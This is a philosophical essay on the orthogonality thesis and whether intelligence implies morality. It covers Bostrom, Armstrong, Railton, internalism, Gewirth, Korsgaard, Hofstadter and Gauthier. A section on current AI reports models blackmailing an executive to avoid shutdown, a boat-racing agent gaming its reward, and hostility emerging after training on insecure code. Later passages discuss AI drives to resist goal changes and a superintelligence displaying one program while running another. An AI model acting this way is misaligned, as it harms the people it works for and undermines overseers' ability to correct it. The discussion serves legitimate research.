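The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI that wants to count the grains of sand on a beach than one with human values, and that we could often predict an AI's goals if we knew who had designed it or whose brain it was copied from. He also says that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be very hard in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people who defend the modest claim about possibility and then talk as if they had shown that hostile AI is likely.

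Bostrom doesn't think the orthogonality thesis depends on Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, he suggests, an agent might have stronger desires that override them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. It might even be so unlike us that it had nothing we could call a belief or a desire.

*The domain of orthogonality* objects that if moral truths are self-motivating, a large part of the graph would be empty. The size of that part depends on how strong the motivation is. If moral knowledge motivates a mind only weakly, a strong enough desire for paperclips will override it. If moral motivation always outweighs everything else, Bostrom's first suggestion fails, and he has to rely on the possibility of superintelligences that remain ignorant of morality or have no beliefs at all.

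### What someone who denies the thesis must believe

Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence and isn't too complicated to use. For instance, an agent that needed twenty years to check what its goal was couldn't get much done.

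Armstrong argues that this could be false only if there were some goal that no efficient system could pursue, whoever built it and however long they had. Suppose a powerful being threatens to destroy a wealthy human society unless the society makes as many paperclips as possible. The society would then be a system pursuing that goal, and anyone who thinks no system could do so efficiently would have to believe that the society couldn't either. Armstrong thinks this conflicts with everything we know about human nature, since people have put great ingenuity into far worse projects for a salary.

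He also describes a way to build such a system:

1. Take an Oracle, an AI that accurately predicts what would happen if someone carried out a given plan.
2. Connect it to a machine of ordinary human ability that wants only paperclips.
3. The machine asks the Oracle how many paperclips each plan would produce.
4. It carries out the plan with the highest number.

The combined system is superintelligent and pursues paperclips. Anyone who denies that it is possible must claim either that nobody could build an Oracle or that its predictions would be useless to anyone with a bad goal. But a weather forecast is as useful to a bomber crew as to a farmer. Every superintelligence must also be able to predict the consequences of its own actions, and Armstrong finds it hard to see why changing its goal would remove that ability.

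A sufficiently wise Oracle might understand what the machine was doing and refuse to answer, but an Oracle doesn't seem to need moral knowledge to predict how much steel a factory will use. The argument is therefore good support for the possibility of great power without a conscience. It is less helpful on whether a mind could *know* what is right and not care, because nothing in the system needs moral beliefs.

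Armstrong also argues against the view that all the superintelligences we could build would end up with one of a few goals. To hold that view, we would have to believe that designers with immoral aims would nearly always fail to stop their machine from developing a conscience, even if they tried hard and saw the change coming. And if AIs tend not to keep the goals their designers intended, their goals could just as well become more varied. To make convergence sound absurd, Armstrong borrows an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. The idea sounds absurd partly because a chess computer knows nothing about hunger.

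### Could a general intelligence question its goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who worry about superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. They consider the orthogonality thesis plausible for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. But they say an AI that could escape human control would need more of the *general* intelligence humans have, and humans can ask whether their goals are worth having.

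Müller and Cannon imagine a hugely improved version of a program that plays Go. In the usual stories, it works out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. To think of this, the program has to look beyond the board. Müller and Cannon ask why it would then stop before realizing that some things are more important than winning at Go. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

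The mathematician Olle Häggström replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that a superintelligent Go player could consider the thought that other things matter more than Go without accepting it, just as it could consider the thought that the moon is made of green cheese. A more intelligent mind should be better at rejecting false thoughts.

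He describes a machine that wants only paperclips and wonders whether it should protect ecosystems instead. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce. Switching to ecosystems would produce fewer, so it decides not to switch. Dung makes much the same reply to Müller and Cannon. A superintelligence may well be able to reconsider its goals, but being able to change a goal doesn't give it a motive to do so.

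The same reasoning can sometimes lead a machine to change its goal. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that captures the paperclip machine and gives it a choice. If the machine changes its goal to protecting ecosystems, its captor will make and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. If it refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip in reach. The machine changes its goal because doing so will result in more paperclips.

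Müller and Cannon's own example of the general fits this account quite well. She gives up the battle to win the war, and she might give up the war to keep her country safe. Each time, she judges one goal by another. If she goes on long enough, she will reach something she wants and doesn't judge by anything else.

But people don't always change in this orderly way. A man who has lived for money may fall seriously ill and afterwards care mainly about his children, without calculating that this would make him richer. Dung offers two explanations of why a superintelligence might differ from him. The first is that a human's real final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This isn't very convincing, since hunger strikers refuse food for a cause, and it seems odd to say they value the cause only as a means to something like breathing. The second is that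 the processes that give AI systems their goals may be separate from the ones that make them intelligent, which needn't be true of humans.

Häggström adds that people are flexible about their goals because they don't know clearly what they want. This seems right, and it points to a gap in the argument about paperclips. The man who fell ill already loved his children, and his illness changed how much that love counted. A machine with a single, perfectly clear goal would have nothing similar to draw on, but nobody knows whether a superintelligence would be like that. Its makers might give it a mix of half-formed aims, and reflection could then change it a good deal. Corabi (2017), in *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher*, argues that conflicts between the goals a superintelligence might adopt could leave it unable to act.

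Reflection would still have to work with the motives a mind already has. It can settle a conflict between greed and compassion in favour of compassion only if the mind has some compassion. Müller and Cannon therefore need a reason to expect every highly intelligent mind to have some moral concern before it reflects.

### Are moral learning and other learning entangled?

The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested such a reason. The abstract of his *The Descent of Moral Sentiment* (2016) proposes that we think about moral cognition the way we think about cognition in general. Foraging animals learn models of their surroundings and of what they could do there. These models include expectations about what will happen and how good or bad it will be. A rat learns where a tunnel leads and whether it is worth going down, and uses both to decide.

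In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) describes sensitivity to ethical concerns as a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features of a situation and respond to them appropriately. In a passage that Dung quotes, he raises the possibility that this capacity and the capacity to respond to evidence have a common root. If they do, we might be unable to remove ethical sensitivity from a highly intelligent system without seriously damaging its ability to solve problems.

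Railton's evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. Psychologists have found, for example, that psychopaths tend to keep playing a card game longer than other people after they start losing money. Perhaps whatever makes them insensitive to other people's suffering also makes them slow to learn from their own losses.

Dung replies that even if this shows that a superintelligence would be good at moral reasoning, it might not care about the results. That is a fair answer to an argument that mentions only reasoning, but Railton's definition also includes responding appropriately. If he is right about the common root, a system that learned well enough would acquire some of the caring along with the understanding. Dung's stronger point is that Railton doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral. At most, the entanglement would make an immoral one less likely,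 which is consistent with the orthogonality thesis.

The evidence for the entanglement is also fairly weak. A good con artist quickly detects that someone is lonely, which is surely an ethically relevant feature, and uses it to steal their money. The rat's model marks the food as good for the rat, which is very different from caring about the good of others. Humans may develop some of that concern because we learn nearly everything as children from people we depend on and love. A mind that learned in some other way could be just as good at prediction without that history.

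### Would a fully rational being drop a worthless goal?

Some people argue that reason alone, without childhood or evolution, would make a mind care about what is right. The forum post *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* gives a probabilistic version of the argument from moral realism. It argues that more intelligent agents tend to have more true beliefs, including moral ones if there are moral facts, so superintelligent agents are likely to be moral. The post concedes in a note that this fails if moral beliefs have no general link with motivation. It also grants that a stronger motive could override a moral one.

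Other forum writers rely on a character Derek Parfit invented in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). This man cares about his pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a *future* Tuesday. On any other day, he would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays and knows exactly how much the agony will hurt. Most people would still call him irrational. So perhaps a final goal can be irrational in itself. A mind vastly more intelligent than ours might then see that paperclips aren't worth pursuing, just as we see that the day of the week makes no difference to a pain.

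Defenders of this argument add that our ability to imagine a brilliant mind devoted to paperclips proves little. We can also imagine a brilliant mind that rejects the theory of evolution, but we don't expect a superintelligence to reject it.

Bostrom also discusses Parfit's character, but takes no position on whether the man is irrational. Bostrom says only that the man need not be unintelligent, since he could still be excellent at prediction and planning.

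The man's indifference to pain on future Tuesdays would get in the way of his plans. Suppose that on Monday he has an appointment for a slightly painful operation on Wednesday. He pays £10 to replace it with an agonising one on Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he cares about pain again, so he pays another £10 to go back to the Wednesday appointment. He has spent £20 to end up where he started, and he will do the same next time. If he wants money for anything, he has a good reason to get rid of his indifference.

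The paperclip machine doesn't have this problem, because its goal is the same on Tuesday as it was on Monday. The Tuesday example is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that intelligent minds will abandon worthless goals. It shows how a strange preference can defeat an agent's other aims, which the agent can notice without knowing what is worth wanting.

Parfit would say that indifference to pain on future Tuesdays is irrational even if it does the person no harm, because pain hurts as much on a Tuesday as on any other day. This is very plausible, but someone who agrees that his preference is irrational might still have it, just as people who are afraid of flying often agree that driving is more dangerous. We would need a further reason to think that recognising the irrationality must get rid of the preference.

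### Realism, knowledge and internalism

Moral internalism might supply that reason. Häggström combines a form of it strong enough to compel action with moral realism and the claim that moral truths can be known, and calls the package the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it holds, his own defence of orthogonality fails and the paperclip machine should eventually give up paperclips. He is sceptical about the Tall Order but doesn't rule it out. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a superintelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow goal and adopt a better one. Häggström answered that a machine that did so must never have had the goal of simply maximising paperclips. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He admits that this reply is somewhat circular, since it assumes that a superintelligence can have a fixed final goal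 of the simpler kind, which is what Lindenfors was questioning.

Armstrong suggested to him that there are possibilities between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. The orthogonality thesis suggests that an AI's goals could end up as almost anything after it reflects, while the Tall Order allows only one set of final goals. There might instead be several possible sets, and the one an AI reached would depend on the goals it started with.

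Even the full Tall Order might not be good for humans. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) in which the moral truth is that we should produce as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that acted on it would convert all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains.

Dung gives some figures on how many specialists accept these views. They come from the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, and concern those who work in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true:

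| | Accept or lean towards | Accept or lean towards the opposite view | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Moral realism** | 65.35% | 25.88% | 11.40% |
| **Moral internalism** | 41.18% | 44.80% | 16.74% |

If these specialists' views on the two questions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would accept both (0.65 × 0.41). The true figure is probably lower because, as Dung notes, moral realists seem more likely than others to reject internalism. Someone who thinks moral facts don't depend on what anyone wants can easily accept that a person might know them and not care.

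Many internalists also hold a weaker view than the Tall Order requires. Some think that a moral judgement motivates only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Others think that a moral judgement always provides *some* motivation, but that other desires can outweigh it. For example, someone might believe that they should give more to charity and feel some motivation to do so, but spend the money on a holiday instead.

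### The amoralist

Dung is willing to grant the strong version of internalism, on which every sincere moral judgement motivates whoever makes it. He thinks this still doesn't protect us, and explains why using the standard counterexample to internalism, the *amoralist*.

Suppose a professor of ethics writes excellent papers and gives her friends wise advice about their moral problems. She says that lying to them would be wrong, but lies to them whenever it suits her, without any reluctance. An externalist says that she knows lying is wrong and doesn't care. A strong internalist can't say this, but usually doesn't deny that such a person could exist, and says instead that she isn't really making moral judgements. Perhaps she uses "wrong" in what R. M. Hare called an inverted-commas sense, to mean roughly "what other people call wrong".

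Dung applies this to a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism is compatible with this happening, and implies only that the machine's statement wasn't a sincere moral judgement. Similarly, if a promise required an intention to keep it, a swindler's assurance that he would repay a loan wouldn't count as a promise, but lending him money would be just as risky.

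This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to derive a machine's good behaviour from the meaning of "moral judgement". It is less satisfactory against those who think that indifference is itself a failure to understand. John McDowell argued in the 1970s that a virtuous person *sees* a situation differently from someone who is unmoved by it. A kind person notices that a guest at a party is shy and uncomfortable, and seeing this properly already involves having a reason to go over and talk to them. On this view, someone who claims to see everything the kind person sees but feels no inclination to help has missed something.

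If McDowell is right, the amoralist's defect is partly one of knowledge. Dung says that amoralists fail to make genuine moral judgements only because they lack the right motivation, not because they lack intelligence. But McDowell denies that we can separate the two in this way, so Dung assumes what McDowell disputes. A defender of moral convergence could then argue that a superintelligence would surely not miss something that an ordinary kind person sees at a party.

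Someone with no sense of humour could study audiences and learn to predict very accurately which jokes will make people laugh. There may be something about the jokes that he doesn't understand, but he could still run a successful comedy club. A machine without the moral perception McDowell describes could similarly predict how people will feel, what they will call wrong and whom they will trust, well enough to deceive them.

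So Dung hasn't shown that a mind could understand morality *completely* and be indifferent to it. He doesn't need to, because he is arguing that a superintelligence could be dangerous, and a machine with a gap in its moral understanding could be very dangerous. Bostrom also says that an agent might be excellent at planning yet lack some faculty it needs to comprehend the moral facts. People who expect all capable minds to share our values have to show that no mind could become highly capable without that faculty, which brings us back to Railton's question about how learning works.

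### What AI systems show

Dung thinks that existing AI systems offer some support for orthogonality. Engineers train many of them by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries various actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to get more of it. The same method can train a program to win at chess or to lose as quickly as possible.

Training can make a program skilled even when the reward is a bad match for what the engineers wanted. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing, and it drove in circles there, crashing into things and catching fire, without finishing the race. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players. Getting better at scoring points would not have led it to finish the race instead.

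A program like this has no concept of a race, so it isn't a mind that knows what it should do and does something else. Dung also leaves open whether engineers could train a system to handle a wide range of real-world tasks using any arbitrary reward. Some abilities might be learnable only by systems with certain kinds of goals.

Language models are a more interesting case because they can discuss ethics. Richard Ren and colleagues found in *Safetywashing* (2024) that models with more general ability also tended to do better on a standard test of moral judgement. Danica Dillion and colleagues, in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), asked Americans to rate advice on moral dilemmas from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. People rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful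 and correct. Their approval is evidence that the model has moral knowledge only if they are good judges of moral advice.

An AI model can judge an act to be wrong and still do it. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave sixteen models from several companies control of email accounts at fictional firms. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical before attempting it. The researchers had deliberately left them few other ways to avoid being shut down. The models may also have suspected a test. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it attempted blackmail far more often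 in runs where it concluded that the situation was real than in runs where it didn't.

These models looked rather like Dung's amoralist, but that doesn't settle the dispute about internalism. An externalist can say that the models knew blackmail was wrong and did it anyway. An internalist can say that they made no judgment and only produced the sentence "this is unethical", as people often do in the texts the models learned from.

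Another experiment bears on Railton's idea. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, saying for instance that AIs should enslave humans. The effect almost disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

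A model's values seem entangled with *one another*, since training models in one kind of bad behaviour led to other kinds. Railton also needs values to be entangled with general ability. If they were, a model that turned hostile should also become much worse at solving problems. It would be worth testing how much worse these models became, after allowing for the effects of training them on bad code.

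No result of this kind could settle a claim about all possible minds. The orthogonality thesis is about which minds could exist, so even a thousand highly intelligent, kind machines wouldn't refute it, because a cruel one might still be possible. A single machine that clearly knew what was right and didn't care would refute the opposite claim, that every sufficiently intelligent mind is moral. But defenders of that claim could always say the machine wasn't intelligent enough, unless they had said beforehand how intelligent it would have to be.

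Good behaviour in current language models is also weak evidence that intelligence brings morality, because they learned from human writing, much of it about what people owe each other, and their developers then trained them directly to behave well. A more informative test would be to train two systems to the same general ability, rewarding one for helping simulated people and the other for harming them, and then ask both the same difficult moral questions. If the harmful one answered just as well, that would count against Railton's suggestion. A strong internalist would say that at most the helpful one had made moral judgements.

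## Can reason alone commit agents with different aims to common rules?

A machine that doesn't care about moral truths still has to choose what to do. Some philosophers think choosing for reasons commits any agent to certain rules, whatever it wants. Others think agents who reason well will cooperate because each of them benefits. Neither view relies on moral truths, so the machine's indifference to such truths wouldn't undermine either argument.

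Immanuel Kant made the best-known claim of the first kind. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he held that the moral law binds every rational being, human or not, and so can't rest on anything peculiar to human nature, such as sympathy. Under one version of the law, we must act only on principles that we could will everyone to follow. Under another, which Christine Korsgaard quotes in *Fellow Creatures*, we must treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. Kant used "humanity" to mean our rational nature, so a rational alien would have it too.

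*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) proposes a similar test for machines. Suppose someone steals a watch from an open display because they want a watch and can get away with taking one. If those reasons justify the theft, they justify it for everyone they apply to. But if all those people stole watches, the shop would tighten security and the thief would no longer get away with it. So the thief can't consistently suppose that everyone with the same reasons steals too.

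This test works badly against very powerful agents. Suppose the thief steals partly because no lock or guard can stop them. That reason might apply only to a single superintelligence, and it would still hold if everyone it applied to stole watches. A Kantian may object that the thief has tailored the reason to pass the test, but being unstoppable is what makes the theft a good plan.

### From my needs to your rights

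The American philosopher Alan Gewirth started from what every agent needs. His argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978) begins with someone who acts for a purpose. Even a burglar thinks his purpose is worth achieving, or he would stay at home. Whatever the purpose, he needs freedom, meaning control over his own behaviour, and well-being, which includes life, health and the other general conditions of successful action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out what he must then accept:

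1. My freedom and well-being are necessary goods.
2. I must have freedom and well-being.
3. Other people should not interfere with my having them.
4. I have rights to freedom and well-being.
5. All agents have rights to freedom and well-being.

The first four steps concern only the burglar's own interests, and Gewirth calls the right in step 4 "prudential". Step 5 is the first moral claim, where the burglar moves from valuing his own agency to valuing ours. He claims his rights solely because he is an agent with purposes. If that is enough to give him rights, it is enough to give everyone rights, so he has to stop burgling. A superintelligence might answer that it claims its rights because of its superior intelligence. Gewirth could reply that it would need freedom and well-being just as much if it were less intelligent.

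How much step 5 achieves depends on what step 3 means. A chess player who wants to win must protect her king, but she doesn't think her opponent ought to leave it alone. She knows he has every reason to attack it. An agent could apparently take the same attitude toward people who threaten its freedom.

Gewirth argues in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?* that this attitude is contradictory. Suppose an agent denies that others ought to leave his freedom and well-being alone. He must then accept that they may interfere, and therefore that it is permissible for him to lack freedom and well-being. But he has already accepted that he *must* have them. Martin Golding objected that an amoralist needn't assert or deny anything about rights, because he doesn't use the concept.

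Gewirth had raised the same objection against himself. He agreed that it would be conclusive if an agent could do without words like "ought", but he thought no agent could. If an amoralist's life is in danger and only running will save him, he will accept "I ought to run". Gewirth inferred that he must also accept "I ought to be free to run", and then "others ought not to stop me".

The last inference is doubtful. If two shipwrecked sailors reach a plank that will support only one of them, each can say "I ought to grab the plank", meaning that his survival requires it. Neither has to add that the other ought to let him, since the other's survival requires the opposite. At this stage of Gewirth's argument, "ought" expresses only what serves the speaker's purposes, which gives the other sailor no reason to comply. Generalising the claim doesn't help, because each sailor can accept that every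 agent will demand the plank and still refuse to give it up.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, translated Gewirth's argument into a formal language and checked it with a proof assistant. They fixed some minor problems and reconstructed it as logically valid, though they did not set out to defend his ethics. Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, want to build on this result. They expect an AI's alignment with human values to fade as it develops, while its rationality can only increase, so they would base its good conduct on its rationality. They say that if Gewirth's argument succeeds, his principle binds any artificial general intelligence.

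But a valid proof commits only those who accept its premises. The sailors can reject the premise that if one agent needs something, others have a duty not to interfere with it. A more rational machine would be better at noticing that it can also reject that premise.

### Could a machine decline to be an agent?

Korsgaard starts from how we value our own choices. Someone who takes up the piano treats it as worth her time because she has chosen it. Korsgaard says in *Valuing Our Humanity* that when we take what is good for us to be good absolutely, we express a value we necessarily place on ourselves. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argued that anyone who values humanity in themselves must also value it in others.

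To justify that step, she argued that reasons are public, much as the meanings of words are. On her view, if I understand your protest that I am hurting you, I have already recognised a reason to stop. The chess player is a problem for this argument too, because she understands her opponent's reasons perfectly and works against them. In *An Adam Smithian Account of Humanity*, Ben-Moshe notes that critics have repeatedly attacked Korsgaard's appeal to public reasons, and he defends a qualified version of her conclusion using Adam Smith's theory of moral feelings. His defence might work for human beings, but it no longer relies on reason alone.

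Korsgaard also holds that certain norms apply to us simply because we are agents, a view known as *constitutivism*. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, explains David Enoch's 2006 objection to this view by a comparison with chess. People aren't playing chess unless they are trying to checkmate their opponent, so the game determines which moves are correct. But if the building is about to collapse, a player has no reason to stay and make the correct move.

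Enoch thinks the norms of agency can't themselves give anything a reason to be an agent. Suppose we tell a paperclip-making machine that it doesn't count as an agent unless it accepts a certain norm. It can reply that it is happy to be a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks the feature that gives rise to the norm. It would go on making paperclips and lose nothing it cared about. To answer it, we would have to give it a reason to be an agent that didn't come from the norms of agency.

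Some constitutivists reply that nobody can escape agency, because even choosing not to act is an action. Silverstein rejects this argument, since people stop being agents whenever they fall asleep. He compares the argument to saying that he can't leave his office because he would first have to do something in it, such as stand up.

His own answer is that questions about reasons only make sense when they are about beings that can act for reasons. An agent can sensibly ask whether to stop being one for a while, for example by having a general anaesthetic, and the norms of agency can support doing so. A being that isn't an agent can't act for reasons, so asking what reasons it has makes no more sense than asking what reasons a squirrel has. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* also argues that agency could give agents reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent.

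Silverstein's answer works only if the defining feature of agency is so basic that no being could reason about what to do without it. A machine that designs factories and outwits its opponents can clearly reason about what to do. If that makes it an agent, even a paperclip machine has the defining feature, and it is hard to see how respect for others could follow from that feature. Kieran Setiya has argued that the aim shared by all action is too thin to tell us much about how to live, an argument Silverstein treats as a separate objection. If constitutivists instead include respect for others in the definition, the machine isn't an agent, but it is just as capable and dangerous.

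### Should identical reasoners cooperate?

Agents might also arrive at common rules by looking after their own interests. Suppose A and B must each choose to cooperate or defect without communicating, and each wants only to maximise its own payoff. In this *prisoner's dilemma*, A's payoff comes first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

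If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true of B. If both follow this argument, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Douglas Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, argued that fully rational players would do better:

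1. If reasoning determines what to do, it gives the same answer to every rational player in the same position.
2. So A and B will either both cooperate or both defect.
3. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.
4. So each should cooperate.

He called players who reason like this, and who know that the others do too, "superrational". Fourny (2017) explains that such players consider only the diagonal of the table, where both make the same choice.

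Hofstadter put a version of the dilemma to twenty friends, who each made one choice that counted against all nineteen others. Each would have received $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, and the six who cooperated got $15 each. One of the defectors, Sidney Nagel, said he had lost sleep trying to justify cooperating, but couldn't see how his choice would affect anyone else's.

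Hofstadter replied that his solution doesn't require any such influence. If a girl in New Hampshire and a boy in California both divide 507 by 13, both will get 39. She can be sure of his answer once she has worked out her own, though neither affects the other.

But the girl doesn't get 39 by asking which answer would be best if everybody gave it. A defector can agree that all rational players will reach the same answer and still hold that the answer is to defect. Step 1 is only that the players will agree, so it doesn't rule out either the defector's argument or Hofstadter's. Hofstadter also relies on the idea that "a valid argument must be universally compelling", at least for rational thinkers. Yet intuitionists and classical mathematicians are competent reasoners who disagree about which proofs are valid.

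The disagreement is over whether A should treat its own choice as *evidence* of what B will do. Many decision theorists say that A should consider only what its choice causes, which leads it to defect. If A does treat its choice as evidence, the better option depends on how similar the players are, measured by *q*, the probability that B makes the same choice as A. Cooperating is worth 3*q* on average, and defecting is worth *q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 5 − 4*q*, so cooperating is better when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

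Hofstadter's argument is most persuasive for two copies of the same program with the same input. If they don't use randomness, they must make the same choice, so neither can get 5. Two superintelligences from different laboratories might be much less alike. Demski notes that Hofstadter never published a full theory and that the principles we can infer from his examples concern symmetric games, in which the players have the same options and payoffs.

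(Players who reason alike don't always have to act alike. Hofstadter imagined a billion-dollar prize for twenty people, which goes to whoever claims it, but only if exactly one person does. If all twenty reason the same way and make a definite choice, nobody wins. If each claims it with a probability of one in twenty, someone wins about 38 per cent of the time.)

### Knowing how the other will reason

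Good reasoners can also fail to cooperate if they aren't sure the others will cooperate. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf imagined twenty people in separate rooms, each with a button. Anyone who presses their button gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person presses, those who held back get nothing.

Holding back is best for someone certain that the other nineteen will too. But if each of the others independently has a 12 per cent chance of pressing, the chance that all nineteen hold back is about 9 per cent. Holding back is then worth about $90 on average, so pressing is better. Everyone can work this out and knows that the others can, so a small doubt may grow until they all press. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt". He thinks quick, logical people may be more prone to it than slow, amiable ones.

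So superrational players need to reason in similar ways, know that they do, know that the others know it, and so on. People rarely know this much about each other.

### Gauthier's constrained agents

David Gauthier tried to justify cooperation without assuming that the agents reason identically. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compared two kinds of self-interested agent. A *straightforward* maximiser always takes the option that benefits it most at the time. A *constrained* maximiser cooperates with those it expects to cooperate, even when it could gain by cheating, and defects against everyone else.

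Suppose a population contains equal numbers of each kind, and its members meet at random to play A and B's game. When two constrained agents meet, they recognise each other 80 per cent of the time and cooperate, and otherwise both defect. They mistake a straightforward maximiser for one of their own 20 per cent of the time. Their average payoff is then:

- **Constrained:** ½ × (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1) + ½ × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0) = 1.7
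- **Straightforward:** ½ × (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1) + ½ × 1 = 1.4

The constrained agents do better because others can usually tell that they are trustworthy. If we change the figures to 60 and 40 per cent, the averages become 1.4 and 1.8, and the constrained agents do worse. Gauthier thought people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their intentions imperfectly but better than by guessing.

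Gauthier thought that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. Derek Parfit objected that a useful disposition can lead to irrational acts. A man facing an armed robber might benefit from a drug that made him temporarily mad, because the robber could no longer frighten him into opening the safe. What he did under the drug would still be irrational. Similarly, an agent may benefit from being disposed to keep promises, although keeping a particular promise would be irrational. Even if Parfit is right, Gauthier has shown how selfish agents could develop a reliable habit of cooperating.

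Programs could meet Gauthier's condition unusually well if they could read each other's code. One simple program cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of it get 3 each, and nobody can exploit it. But it also defects against a program that behaves the same way and has one extra space in its code, so researchers have looked for programs that recognise a wider range of cooperators. A superintelligence might defeat such a test by displaying one program and running another.

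Gauthier also proposed a rule for sharing the gains from cooperation. Suppose A could earn 10 alone, B could earn 40 alone, and together they could earn 100. The most A can claim is 60, since B won't accept less than 40, and the most B can claim is 90, since A won't accept less than 10. Gauthier's rule is roughly that each should give up the same fraction of the difference between its highest claim and what it could earn alone. A then gets 35 and B gets 65, so each gains 25 from the bargain. B ends up with more because it could earn more alone.

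### When one side is far stronger

To see what happens when A becomes much stronger than B, we only have to change one number in the prisoner's dilemma. If both defect, A now takes most of what it wants despite B's resistance, and gets 4 instead of 1:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 4, 1 |

By the usual argument A should still defect, and now Hofstadter's argument leads to the same conclusion. If A is certain that B will make the same choice, A can expect 4 from defecting and only 3 from cooperating. B would still much prefer mutual cooperation but has no way to make it worthwhile for A. Gauthier's argument also fails, because A does worse by cooperating even with a perfectly trustworthy partner.

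Gauthier tried to limit the effects of power by requiring that nobody start bargaining from a position gained by harming the other party. He argued that people who had been robbed wouldn't willingly keep an agreement based on the robbery. This is a good argument when the robber needs their willing cooperation, but a machine that could run and guard its own factories wouldn't need it. Gauthier accepted that a morality based on mutual benefit leaves out those who have nothing to offer, including animals.

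A strong agent could still have selfish reasons for restraint. It might be unsure how strong it is, or expect to meet a stronger agent that would judge it by its record. But these reasons depend on its circumstances, so equally rational agents in different circumstances could reach opposite conclusions.

### Wanting the same things

Wanting the same things might not make agents more likely to cooperate, because they can come into conflict over something only one of them can have. Kant illustrated this in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) with a remark attributed to King Francis I of France, that he wanted what the Emperor Charles V wanted, when each wanted Milan for himself.

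In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves, resist changes to their goals, improve their own abilities and acquire resources, unless their designers prevented it. Bostrom calls this overlap in instrumental goals *instrumental convergence*. It doesn't conflict with the orthogonality thesis, which is about final goals.

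Suppose one machine wants to make paperclips and another wants to calculate digits of pi. Neither cares about the other's goal, but both want the same power station, which produces 100 units of electricity a day. If they fight, the damage will permanently reduce this to 80 units, and the winner will take everything. With equal chances of winning, each would average 40 units a day from fighting, so both do better by agreeing to take 50 each.

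If the paperclip machine has a 95 per cent chance of winning, it can expect 76 units from fighting and the other machine can expect 4. An agreement is still possible, but only if the paperclip machine gets at least 76 of the 100 units. If a fight would do no damage, the weaker machine could get at most 5 units from an agreement. So both machines may have good reasons to negotiate, but the terms depend on their strength and how much a fight would destroy.

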